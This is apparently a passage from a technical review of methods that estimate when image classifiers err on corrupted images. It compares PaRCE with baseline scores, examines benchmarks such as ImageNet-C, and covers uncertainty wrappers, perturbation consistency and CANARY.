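At the strongest settings, people may no longer be able to recognise the image. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose human vision as the standard, so a change that doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect a classifier's.

The researchers first needed a common scale, since a brightness factor of 2 and a noise setting of 40 aren't comparable. Even the same increase in brightness can help a dark photograph and hurt a bright one. They used visual information fidelity, an existing measure of image quality, to express each change as a number from 0 (no visible loss) to 1. They avoided mean squared error because, like the usual reconstruction loss, it matches perceived change poorly.

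About 2,000 people then looked at photographs for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one showed a car. For each kind of change, Hu and colleagues looked for the point where people's accuracy dropped significantly. On ImageNet photographs, this point was 0.77 for contrast, 0.91 for Gaussian noise and 0.94 for JPEG compression. For brightness, they report 0.87 in their table but 0.80 in their text. People tolerated less change on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, where the limits were 0.63 for contrast and 0.60 for JPEG compression.

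None of the 13 classifiers tested met the standard with 95% confidence, but some came close. With Gaussian noise within the human limit, ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 99.5% to 99.1%.

These human limits don't transfer directly to road signs, because telling a car from other things takes much less detail than telling an 80 from a 30, and the experiment didn't include pixelation. They help decide whether a classifier's failure is excusable, but a competency score should be low for a sign that the classifier misreads, whether or not a person could read it.

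### ImageNet-C and later benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the best-known standard tests, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, in 2019. These apply 19 kinds of corruption at five fixed strengths to images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The fixed settings let researchers compare classifiers on identical images. The PaRCE settings don't allow this, since Pohland and Tomlin chose them separately for each dataset. They preferred their own data because the existing collections had little relevance to outdoor robots.

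The fixed strengths are somewhat arbitrary. Hu and colleagues found that ImageNet-C goes beyond the human limit for brightness but stops short of it for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost. The images also cluster at certain strengths, and this can change which classifier ranks best. On CIFAR-10-C, a network called RLAT ranked first of seven under JPEG compression. It ranked fifth when Hu and colleagues sampled compression strengths across the whole human range.

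ImageNet-C also tests some changes in only one direction. Its brightness corruption always brightens the image and its contrast corruption always reduces contrast, so a good result doesn't show that a method works on dim photographs, where PaRCE's autoencoder is most likely to give misleading results.

Among later test sets, ImageNet-C-bar adds corruptions that look unlike the original ones, to identify classifiers whose training happened to resemble the test. 3D Common Corruptions uses scene depth, so that fog can thicken with distance. Researchers still use the 2019 sets. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) used CIFAR-10-C and its companion CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of gradually changing images. They found that measures that predict a network's performance on new clean images don't reliably predict its performance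 on corrupted ones. They also state that they did not test the assumption that the corruptions leave the probability of each label unchanged. That assumption is doubtful for strong pixelation.

### Synthetic changes and real cameras

A photograph taken in poor light has more noise relative to its brightness than a bright photograph that a computer has dimmed. Light arrives as separate photons, and the random variation in their number is about the square root of the count. A pixel that collects 400 photons varies by about 20, or 5%. In a quarter of the light, it collects 100 and varies by about 10, or 10%. Dimming the finished photograph leaves the relative noise at 5%.

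The brightness factor also understates the change in light. In most image files, light is roughly proportional to the stored value raised to the power 2.2, so a brightness factor of 0.25 corresponds to about a twentieth of the light, and a factor of 3 to about eleven times as much. At a factor of 0.25, a pixel that would have collected 400 photons collects about 19, with a variation of 23%. In practice, the camera would lengthen the exposure or amplify the signal, so the photograph might be blurred or noisy but not especially dark. The PaRCE tests change only one property at a time, so they don't cover these combined effects.

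Real overexposure resembles the synthetic kind more closely, since both turn bright areas uniformly white. But headlights or low sun often overexpose only part of a sign, while a brightness factor affects the whole image equally. Sensor noise is likewise stronger in some parts of an image than in others, and the camera's processing spreads it across neighbouring pixels. Uniform noise that is independent at every pixel may be easier to detect with an autoencoder than real camera noise at night.

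Weather is harder still to imitate. Hu and colleagues used a safety checklist to link image changes to hazards such as reduced light and poor focus, but their frost is an artificial overlay on a clear photograph. They also sampled the strength of each change uniformly, and acknowledge that this may not suit every application, since heavy snow matters less for a car in the tropics. Synthetic changes are best for finding which property of an image disrupts a score, because everything else stays the same. Estimating how often the score will be wrong on wet roads at night requires labelled photographs taken in those conditions.

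## How well competency scores track accuracy on altered images

Pohland and Tomlin tested whether PaRCE falls when a change in brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixelation makes a classifier less accurate. They computed PaRCE and eleven other scores for the altered lunar, speed-limit and park images, and measured how well each score separated settings with high accuracy (at least 90%), medium accuracy and low accuracy (below 50%). PaRCE performed best in most comparisons. But the test compares groups of images, so a score can do well by responding to image damage even if it doesn't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones.

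### The eleven baselines

Four of the baselines measure the classifier's confidence. They are the MSP, the MSP after temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of separately trained networks. The Mahalanobis distance and k-NN use distances between features. The other five come mostly from research on detecting OOD images:

- **Energy** is the logarithm of exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K), where the z values are the logits. It is high when at least one logit is large.
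- **ODIN** shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence, and softens the softmax with a high temperature. It relies on confidence rising more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.
- **OpenMax** adds an "unknown" class, and moves probability to it when an image's logits are far from the averages of the known classes.
- **DICE** removes the final-layer weights that usually contribute least, then computes the energy.
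- **KL-matching** compares an image's softmax probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class. An image scores high if it closely matches one of these patterns.

Pohland and Tomlin chose popular methods that are easy to run with PyTorch-OOD, a public software library. They did not include ALICE, but the Mahalanobis distance is the main component of ALICE's ID factor.

### PaRCE against the baselines

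The table shows the AUROC for separating high-accuracy from low-accuracy images.

| | Lunar | Speed limits | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaRCE | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ensemble | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| KL-matching | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| MSP | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| OpenMax | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
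| DICE | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| ODIN | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| k-NN | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.49 |

PaRCE led by a large margin on the lunar and park images, where the ensemble came second. On the speed-limit signs, KL-matching came within 0.06 of PaRCE, and the MSP came within 0.07 with almost no computation.

PaRCE is the MSP multiplied by an estimated probability that the image is in-distribution, so its advantage over the MSP must come from the autoencoder. The autoencoder helped little or not at all with the 20 unfamiliar signs, but it evidently reconstructed many of the altered sign images poorly.

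The park results changed even more. The ID factor made PaRCE worse than the MSP at finding errors on clean park images, but on the altered ones it raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.87. The autoencoder therefore seems to be much better at detecting altered images than scenes the classifier tends to misclassify.

Pohland and Tomlin compared three pairs of groups on three datasets with three measures, for 27 comparisons in total. PaRCE had the best or joint best value in 23 of them. Three of the four exceptions were comparisons between the medium- and low-accuracy groups. On the park images, PaRCE's AUROC for that pair was only 0.57, below KL-matching at 0.60 and the ensemble at 0.58. On the speed-limit signs, it tied with KL-matching and DICE at 0.77.

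The formula may explain this weakness. In the earlier example, a noise setting of 120 raised the loss by about 37 standard deviations. A setting of 60 would still raise it by about 9, so both images would get an ID factor of practically zero, even if the classifier labels 20% of images correctly at the stronger setting and 70% at the weaker one. PaRCE could then detect that an image was altered, but not how much the alteration lowers accuracy. This would fit the park results, where PaRCE separated high from medium accuracy well (AUROC 0.85) but hardly separated medium from low.

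### False-alarm rates

At a threshold that caught 95% of the low-accuracy images, PaRCE also flagged 74% of the high-accuracy images in the lunar dataset, 68% in the speed-limit sign dataset and 77% in the park dataset. Every baseline did worse. A rover or car that stopped for every flagged image would stop for most of the images its classifier handles well.

These rates also mean that the top-scoring 5% of low-accuracy images scored higher than roughly two thirds to three quarters of the high-accuracy ones. The classifier may have labeled some of these top-scoring images correctly despite the damage, so their high scores would be appropriate. Others may be dimmed images that it mislabeled but that the autoencoder reconstructed with little error. The published tables don't distinguish the two.

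A less demanding threshold would raise far fewer false alarms. On the speed-limit signs, PaRCE's KS distance was 0.83, so at some threshold the share of low-accuracy images caught is 83 percentage points higher than the share of high-accuracy images flagged. That threshold therefore catches at least 83% of the low-accuracy images, and because it catches less than 95% of them, it flags at most 12% of the high-accuracy ones. On the lunar images, the same reasoning gives a threshold that catches at least 73% and flags at most 22%.

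Many baselines had a false-alarm rate of 1.00, sometimes even with a respectable AUROC. The ensemble, for example, had an AUROC of 0.70 on the park images but flagged every high-accuracy image. Tied scores at the maximum can cause this. Suppose every high-accuracy image scores exactly 1, as do 60% of the low-accuracy images, while the other 40% score less. When a random low-accuracy image is paired with a random high-accuracy one, it scores lower 40% of the time and ties 60% of the time. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. But catching 95% of the low-accuracy images requires flagging images that score 1, which means flagging every image.

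If more than 5% of the low-accuracy images tie at the highest possible score, the false-alarm rate is 1.00, however well the score separates the remaining images.

Exact ties between scores are common because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the usual 32-bit format, the top softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the others by about 17. Pohland and Tomlin report that the MSP and temperature scaling gave most lunar and park images a score close to the maximum, regardless of accuracy. Storing the difference between the top two logits, or using a more precise number format, would break many of the ties, but this would help only if wrong predictions had smaller leads than correct ones.

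### Doubts about some of the figures

The energy score's false-alarm rate was also 1.00 on the lunar and park images, even though the score has no upper limit and so shouldn't be affected by ties at the maximum. Its AUROC on altered images was always within 0.01 of the MSP's. These similarities are surprising because the two scores measure different things, since adding 5 to every logit raises the energy by 5 but leaves the MSP unchanged.

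One possible explanation is that the program computed the energy from the softmax probabilities instead of the logits. The result would then rise and fall almost exactly with the MSP and have a maximum. The same error would distort other baselines that need logits, such as OpenMax and ODIN. This is a guess from the published numbers, but if it is right, PaRCE's lead over these methods is partly due to how they were run.

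The park figures are also inconsistent with each other. If a threshold flags a share t of the low-accuracy images and a share f of the high-accuracy ones, it correctly orders a random pair, one from each group, with probability t × (1 − f). This is never less than t − f, so the AUROC can't be lower than the KS distance. On the park images, however, the ensemble has a KS distance of 0.76 and an AUROC of 0.70, while k-NN has 0.71 and 0.49. PaRCE's values, 0.88 and 0.87, also violate this bound, though narrowly.

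In separating medium from low accuracy on the park images, k-NN has the best KS distance, at 0.67 to PaRCE's 0.37, but its AUROC is slightly worse than guessing. These results contradict each other, so the two measures must come from different scores or different groups of images. The lunar and speed-limit tables don't have this contradiction, so they are better evidence for PaRCE.

### Damaged signs that look more familiar

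On the speed-limit signs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.31 and k-NN had 0.23. This means that the image from the low-accuracy group looked more familiar in 69% of random pairs with the Mahalanobis distance and in 77% with k-NN. Pohland and Tomlin, however, describe the Mahalanobis scores as similar across the groups.

A coding error that reversed the scores is an unlikely cause, because on the same dataset both scores correctly ranked the 20 unfamiliar signs as farther from the training images, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.83. The alterations must have moved the badly classified signs closer to the training features, or the well-classified ones farther away. Pohland and Tomlin don't explain the result, but either could happen for simple geometric reasons.

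Damage can erase differences between photographs. A clean photograph of an 80 sign differs from the average 80 sign in tilt, lighting and background, and each difference adds to its distance from the class centre. Suppose there are 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within the class. A typical clean image is then √512 = 22.6 units from the centre and about 32 units from another image of the same class. If pixelation halves the image's deviations but also shifts its features by 10 units in a new direction, its distance from the centre falls to √(128 + 100) = 15.1, and its distance from a typical training image falls to about 27. The damaged image looks more familiar by both measures, even though its features have moved in a direction that could change the label.

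The shift and the loss of variation have opposite effects, so the outcome depends on the dataset and the kind of damage. If the shift in this example were 30 units instead of 10, the damaged image would be 32 units from the centre and look less familiar than a clean one. This may be why the Mahalanobis distance worked moderately well on the lunar images, with an AUROC of 0.65.

Severe damage can also remove the differences between many images. If brightening erases most of the digits, the classifier may compute almost the same features for every sign and give them all the same label. If those features lie near the centre of the "30" class, an overexposed 80 sign would get a small distance and a wrong label. Only the actual 30 signs would be labelled correctly, so accuracy would be low.

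The reversal could also occur if harmless changes made the high-accuracy images look less familiar than the low-accuracy ones. The high-accuracy images are altered too, and some alterations may make a sign easier to read. For example, doubling the contrast of an 80 sign could strengthen the features that identify an 8. The classifier would then label the sign correctly, even though those features were well outside their usual range.

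Plotting the average distance at each setting would show which explanation is correct. If distances fall steadily as pixelation gets coarser, lost variation is the likely cause. If they rise mainly at higher contrast settings that leave accuracy intact, stronger features are a better explanation. Reversing the score would give k-NN an AUROC of 0.77 on the signs, but it wouldn't help on the lunar images, where the k-NN score carries no information in either direction.

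This result suggests a problem for ALICE. Its ID factor would probably rise on signs like these as the damage got worse, and its transfer classifier might not offset the rise because it uses the same features.

### What the test rewards

The groups in this test depend on the average accuracy at each setting, not on whether the classifier labelled each image correctly. Pohland and Tomlin don't discuss the effect of this choice, but it is easy to calculate. Suppose the classifier labels 95% of the high-accuracy group and 40% of the low-accuracy group correctly. An oracle score would be 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one, which separates them as well as any score could.

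A random pair contains a correct image from the high group and a wrong one from the low group with a probability of 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. Both images are correct with a probability of 0.38 and both are wrong with a probability of 0.03. These pairs are ties and count half, so the oracle's AUROC is

0.57 + (0.38 + 0.03)/2 = 0.775

A detector that recognises only the corruption does better. If it gives every image in the high group one score and every image in the low group the same lower score, it orders every pair of images from different groups correctly and gets an AUROC of 1.0. But within the low group, it can't distinguish the 40% of labels that are correct from the 60% that are wrong.

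For any two groups, the oracle's AUROC is

1/2 + (accuracy of the high group − accuracy of the low group)/2

To match PaRCE's 0.87 on the speed-limit signs, the oracle, which knows every error, would need a difference of 74 percentage points between the two groups' accuracies, so the low group's accuracy could be at most 26%. Pohland and Tomlin plot the accuracy at each setting but don't give the average for each group. If the low group's average is above 26%, PaRCE scored higher on this test than the oracle would.

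The same calculation changes how to interpret PaRCE's false-alarm rates. With the accuracies above, the oracle gives a score of 1 to 40% of the low group and nearly all of the high group. A threshold that catches 95% of the low group therefore has to flag scores of 1, which makes the oracle's false-alarm rate 1.00. If the program broke ties at random, the rate would still be 0.88. PaRCE's rates of 0.68 to 0.77 are poor for a detector of damaging settings, but they don't show that PaRCE predicts errors poorly.

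The corruption detector isn't necessarily a bad competency estimator. If it gives 0.95 to every image in the high group and 0.40 to every image in the low group, its scores are perfectly calibrated. If it gives the low group 0.05 instead, its AUROC for separating the groups is still 1.0, but the low group's scores are far too low. With groups of equal size, this raises the Brier score from 0.14 to 0.21, while the oracle's is 0.

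PaRCE may have this second problem. Pohland and Tomlin report that it tends to give low-accuracy images scores close to zero, and they count this as a success. Such scores are right for a setting where the classifier gets nearly every image wrong, but at a setting with 45% accuracy they are too low by about 0.45 on average.

### When detection and accuracy diverge

Tests on handwritten digits clearly show that a score can detect damage well but be a poor guide to how often the classifier is wrong. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, trained several classifiers on clean digits from MNIST, a standard collection. They then altered 2,000 test images by adding Gaussian noise, moving the digit three pixels to the right or hiding a small square in the middle.

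The main method, CDEC, combines three networks and considers every weighted average of their class probabilities. Its uncertainty score is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy among these averages, so it usually rises when the networks disagree. Noise lowered CDEC's accuracy from about 98% to 48%, but its uncertainty score still separated noisy digits from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.93.

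The researchers also tested a Bayesian method, which averages the predictions of many randomly drawn versions of each network. It labelled 90% of the same noisy digits correctly, and its uncertainty score detected the noise with an AUROC of 0.79. A system that rejected every image it recognised as noisy would therefore reject about nine correct labels for every wrong one with the Bayesian method, compared with about one with CDEC.

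The Bayesian method's score also did not track how much the damage reduced accuracy. It was slightly better at distinguishing clean digits from noisy ones than from partly hidden ones, for which its AUROC was 0.76. But the classifier mislabelled only 10% of the noisy digits, compared with 28% of the partly hidden ones.

The oracle formula gives the AUROC for separating noisy from clean digits using only knowledge of which labels are wrong. With the accuracies that Caprio and colleagues report, this is about 0.75 for CDEC and 0.54 for the Bayesian method. Both uncertainty scores did much better, so they must also have responded to noise in images that the classifier labelled correctly. This could be reasonable, since a correct label on a noisy digit may have been partly luck. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so it can't show whether the scores changed by the right amount.

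Caprio and colleagues point out that detecting corrupted images differs from ranking the errors among them. On clean digits, CDEC's score ranked wrong predictions above correct ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but they don't report the figure for noisy digits. The experiment also used small networks on simple grey images, so its percentages are weak evidence about road signs.

The distinction matters particularly for PaRCE, which could use the same autoencoder for a classifier that is accurate on noisy images and for one that isn't. If the reconstruction loss for a noisy image of a sign is high enough, both classifiers get a score of practically zero, although one may be right 90% of the time and the other 48%.

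### What the tables leave out

The biggest gap is that Pohland and Tomlin don't report separate results for each kind of alteration. Their groups mix all five, and the overall AUROC can be good even if the score fails completely on one of them. Suppose PaRCE ranks overexposed low-accuracy images no better than chance but ranks all other low-accuracy images perfectly. The overall AUROC could then be 0.87 with 26% of the low-accuracy images overexposed, or 0.83 with 34%.

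Mixing the alterations could also make a score that responds to only some of them look better than it is. If most of the low-accuracy images are noisy or pixelated and most of the high-accuracy ones have altered brightness or contrast, a simple noise detector would rank the groups well. The paper plots accuracy for each property, which shows roughly which settings reduced accuracy the most, but it doesn't plot the scores in the same way.

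The tables also give no calibration error for altered images, so readers can't tell from them whether a score of 0.7 on a pixelated sign means a 70% chance that the label is correct. A planner needs that probability to weigh the risk of driving on against the drawbacks of stopping. Box plots in the appendix show the scores for each accuracy group, but a group can cover a wide range of accuracies.

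The figures have no error bars. Each photograph can appear up to 30 times, once at each setting, and the results for its different versions are closely related. The number of altered images therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Training the classifier and the autoencoder again from a different random start might also change the results.

All three classifiers are convolutional networks trained for these tasks, and the results may not extend to large modern networks. PaRCE needs an autoencoder that mirrors the classifier and is trained on the same images. Training one could take a lot of computation for a large network, or be impossible if the training images aren't available. A large classifier may also tolerate more noise and pixelation while its autoencoder still reconstructs the degraded images poorly. In that case, PaRCE would raise more false alarms as the classifier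 became more robust.

No other group appears to have published a replication of these tests. Martin's public review of the paper's first version, from February 2025, contains no new experiments. Martin offered to review the paper again if Pohland and Tomlin thoroughly revised the description of the method. A replication wouldn't need much new work, because they have released their code, datasets and trained models.

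### A test of individual predictions

A better test would record, for every photograph at every setting, the kind and strength of the alteration, the true and predicted labels, the MSP, the ID probability and the competency score. Pohland and Tomlin must already have computed most of these values to produce their tables.

One could then compare correct with incorrect predictions at a single setting. Suppose the classifier labels 450 of 1,000 signs correctly at a noise setting of 80. A detector that gives all 1,000 signs the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, and the oracle has 1.0. This comparison fixes the problem in the grouped test, where the detector beats the oracle.

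A score that measures damage could still do better than 0.5 at a single setting, because the same change harms some images more than others. Tripling the brightness, for example, erases more detail from a pale photograph than from a dark one. A score that reflects this difference helps predict errors even if it uses no information about the labels.

With 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.014. At a setting with 95% accuracy, the same 1,000 predictions would include only 50 errors, and the standard error would be two or three times as large. To compare results across settings, one should resample each photograph together with all its altered versions, because those versions aren't independent.

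Calibration needs to be checked separately at each setting, starting with a comparison of the average score and the accuracy. Suppose the classifier is 45% accurate on both a noisy set and a dimmed set of the same size. If PaRCE averages 0.05 on the noisy images and 0.85 on the dimmed ones, its overall average is 0.45, which matches the accuracy. But a car relying on these scores would reject many noisy signs that were labelled correctly and trust many dimmed signs that were labelled wrongly. Calculating the ECE and Brier score for each kind of alteration would show both problems.

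The test should also include the mostly harmless blur and sharpness settings that Pohland and Tomlin dropped. Its baselines should include ALICE and a plain threshold on PaRCE's reconstruction loss.

Finally, one could train a second classifier with the same architecture on noisy images and compute competency scores for both classifiers on the same test set. If this training raised accuracy at a noise setting of 60 from 50% to 90%, the average competency score at that setting should rise by about 0.4. If the score stayed near zero for both classifiers, it would be measuring the noise rather than the classifier's accuracy on noisy images.

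## Other predictors of a classifier's errors, tested under image corruption

PaRCE's autoencoder is trained without information about which images the classifier labels correctly. A more direct approach is to run the classifier on labelled images, record which predictions are right, and train a second model to predict that outcome. This second model can learn that the classifier gets some odd-looking images right and some ordinary-looking ones wrong. However, it can learn only from the errors in its training data, and corruption can produce errors of a different kind.

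### Learning from the classifier's own errors

An error-trained predictor needs labelled images that the classifier didn't train on, because a network gets nearly all of its training images right. Errors are scarce even on new images, since a classifier with 96% accuracy makes only 200 errors on 5,000 of them. The predictor's input can be the image, the classifier's features, its logits or some outside measurement. Its output is usually the probability that the classifier's label is correct, so it estimates competency directly.

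ConfidNet, which Corbière, Thome and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a second network that reads the classifier's features and predicts the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. For the overexposed 80 sign, which the classifier labels "30" with an MSP of 0.978, a perfect ConfidNet would output 0.018, the probability given to "80". The classifier's prediction must be correct if the true label's probability is above 0.5 and, with seven classes, must be wrong if that probability is below 1/7. Between those values, the prediction could be either correct or wrong.

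Other early methods attached a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to each of several layers of the network. A meta-model then used all the probes' outputs to predict whether the final label was right. For example, if the middle layers' probes predicted "80" but the last layer predicted "30", the disagreement could reveal an error that the MSP missed.

All these predictors depend on the link between their inputs and the classifier's errors staying the same. Suppose that on clean photographs the classifier mislabels 20% of small, distant signs and 1% of large, near ones. A predictor trained on these photographs learns to give small signs a score of 0.80 and large signs 0.99. If glare then makes the classifier mislabel 60% of all signs, large signs still score 0.99, although only 40% of their labels are correct. Training on more clean photographs wouldn't help, because the predictor has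 already learned the relationship that holds for them.

### Uncertainty wrappers

One remedy is to give the predictor measurements of conditions such as glare. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposed a separate component that estimates a model's error probability partly from measured conditions such as rain or darkness. The component treats the model as a black box, so it doesn't need the model's features or logits.

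*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how to estimate a model's uncertainty with a decision tree. Engineers first list the conditions that could affect the model and find a way to measure each, such as a rain sensor or a network trained to detect rain. They then train a decision tree on the model's right and wrong answers to divide the conditions into groups with similar error rates, such as "dark and raining". Finally, they estimate each group's error rate on a separate, representative set of labelled images.

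The wrapper reports an upper bound on this error rate instead of the rate itself. If the model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 calibration images in a group, the observed rate is 10%, but the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is about 13%. Every image in that group would then get a competency score of about 0.87.

Decision trees have abrupt boundaries, so in a pedestrian detector, moving a person from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away could change the estimate sharply. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives. Random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising, but all five were slower and harder to interpret.

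Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested uncertainty wrappers on German road signs. The data were 1,307 series of about 30 photographs, each series taken as a car approached one sign. They added nine kinds of damage to the photographs: rain, darkness, haze, two kinds of backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. They chose realistic combinations using German weather records and street locations.

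The classifier misread 7.89% of the single test images. The wrapper had a Brier score of 0.0661, compared with 0.0726 for assigning every image the average accuracy. Accounting for the conditions therefore reduced the Brier score by only 9%. The estimates were well calibrated, but a wrapper of this kind can't distinguish a misread sign from a correctly read one in the same weather.

The wrapper became much more useful when it used up to ten consecutive images. Groß and colleagues first combined the labels by majority vote, which cut the average error rate to 5.57%. The extended wrapper also used the history of the series, including the share of earlier labels that agreed with the vote. Its Brier score was 0.0356, 32% below the 0.0526 from giving every case the same score. For 65.9% of cases, it put an upper bound of 0.72% on the error probability.

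The same error tends to recur across a series of images, because rain or a dirty sign affects every image. A system therefore shouldn't treat repeated readings as independent evidence. Groß and colleagues found that multiplying the error probabilities of successive images, which turns two 10% risks into 1%, gives highly overconfident estimates.

This dependence also weakens the 99.9% confidence in the bounds. The calibration set had about 110,000 images, but they came from only 392 series, each altered in 28 ways. The standard calculation assumes the images are independent, which makes the bounds too tight. On the test signs, though, the extended wrapper had no measurable overconfidence.

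The more serious limitation is that the test images had the same nine kinds of damage as the training images. The wrapper probably also received the exact settings used to create the damage, while a real car would have to estimate them. If a faulty video link pixelated the image, a wrapper with no measure of pixelation would give the same score as before. The framework includes a separate check that detects use outside the intended conditions, but Groß and colleagues left it out of this experiment. They also didn't compare the wrapper with the MSP.

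Wrappers have an advantage over PaRCE on dark images because a light sensor measures the darkness directly, while an autoencoder may reconstruct a dimmed sign with less error than the undimmed one. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) applies a related idea to automated parking. It combines environmental conditions with an object detector's uncertainty in a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of several events depend on one another.

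### Changing the image and checking the label

Perturbation consistency checks whether the classifier still gives the same label after the image is altered slightly. It needs no list of conditions. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026), Kalita and Singh tested this idea with six small changes: a 2° rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and mild JPEG compression.

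The consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of the six changes that leave the label the same, and one minus the average change in the MSP. If the label stays the same under five changes and the MSP moves by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.94)/2 = 0.89. The score is only for ranking, so 0.89 doesn't mean an 89% chance of being correct.

On clean images, consistency predicted errors less well than the MSP. Its average AUROC was 0.819, against 0.876 for the MSP, across 16 combinations of network and dataset in which only the final layer was trained for the task. For 14 networks fully trained on CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.904 for consistency and 0.920 for the MSP. Consistency also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

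Kalita and Singh explain this with a short proof. The margin is the gap between the two largest logits. A small change to the image shifts the logits, and the label can flip only if the shift is large enough to close the gap:

margin ≤ √2 × (length of the shift in the logits)

The overexposed sign had logits of 8 for "30" and 4 for "80", a margin of 4, so no shift shorter than 2.83 could flip the label. Whether a label flips depends on the margin, which the classifier already provides, and on the size of the shift. Consistency adds information only if the shift tends to differ between right and wrong predictions with the same logits. Among clean images with similar margins, the size of the shift separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of just 0.515.

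Kalita and Singh found a different result under noise when they tested the 14 CIFAR-10 networks on all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Under the four kinds of noise, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38, and the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring was the most informative of the six small changes, with an AUROC of 0.878 on its own, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

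On images that were already blurred, consistency scored about 0.04 lower than the margin. Across all 19 corruptions, its AUROC was 0.828, slightly below the MSP's 0.835.

Kalita and Singh then trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. The table shows how much the consistency features improved its AUROC on noisy images, depending on the training images.

| Training images | Gain under noise |
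|---|---|
| The same corruption | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |
| Only other families, such as blur and weather | 0.002 |

The 0.002 difference is not statistically significant. When the model was trained on other families and tested on blur instead, the consistency features lowered the AUROC by 0.046.

The plain consistency score beat the margin on noisy images without any training on labelled examples, so the useful signal was still present. The trained model failed because it had learned the wrong weight for that signal. It should rely heavily on consistency under noise and hardly at all under blur, and training on one family of corruptions doesn't give the right weight for another. It is therefore impossible to know in advance whether adding consistency will help or hurt under an unforeseen corruption. Labelled examples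 of a related corruption seem to be the minimum needed to tell. Another option is to identify the corruption type first and choose the weights accordingly, but this also requires a list of expected types.

Stronger test changes don't solve the problem. When Kalita and Singh strengthened all six changes, the AUROC on clean images fell from 0.903 to 0.755.

Stable predictions can also be wrong. Kalita and Singh tested seven networks on a set of retinal scans, with only the final layer of each trained for the task. All seven kept their labels under more than 91% of the small changes but classified only 57% to 66% of the scans correctly. This was partly because some diseases were rarer in the training set than in the test set, so the networks missed them with high confidence. An overexposed 80 sign could cause the same problem. Once the left-hand strokes of the 8 have turned white, slight blur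 or extra contrast can't restore them, and the label may stay at "30".

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks errors. When a system rejects doubtful predictions, its users also need to know the error rate among the predictions it accepts. The risk-coverage curve plots this error rate (the risk) against the share of images accepted (the coverage). The area under the curve, or AURC, averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better.

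Suppose a classifier labels five images, and their predictions, from highest score to lowest, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Images accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.40 |

The AURC is the average of the last column, 0.197. A perfect ranking would put both errors last and give an AURC of 0.130. The difference, 0.067, is the excess AURC, which Shin and Kim use as their main measure.

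An accurate classifier can have a good plain AURC even if it ranks its errors badly. Suppose a second classifier makes only one error on the five images and ranks it third. Its AURC is 0.157, better than the first classifier's 0.197. A perfect ranking would have given it 0.040, so its excess is 0.117, which is worse than the first classifier's. A third version, the AUGRC, replaces the risk with the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of images. The first classifier's AUGRC is (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4)/5 = 0.16.

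### CANARY

Shin and Kim's CANARY, also from October 2026, is meant to add information to the MSP without learning from any corrupted images. It builds on their observation that the MSP misses many small changes in the features. Most distance scores don't capture these changes well either, because they largely measure how clearly the features point to one class, which the MSP already reflects. For example, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all classes raised the AUROC of distance scores by 5.6 percentage points when they were used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they were combined with the MSP.

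CANARY therefore removes the main directions of variation before measuring distance:

1. It collects the features of correctly classified training images and finds the 512 directions in which they vary most. It discards those directions and keeps the rest, called the residual. For ViT-B/16, 256 of the 768 dimensions remain.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance from the image's residual to the 100th-nearest residual in the predicted class.
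3. It converts the distance into the share of correctly classified validation images that are farther away, and it converts the MSP into a similar percentile.
4. It combines the two percentiles in a weighted average of their logarithms.

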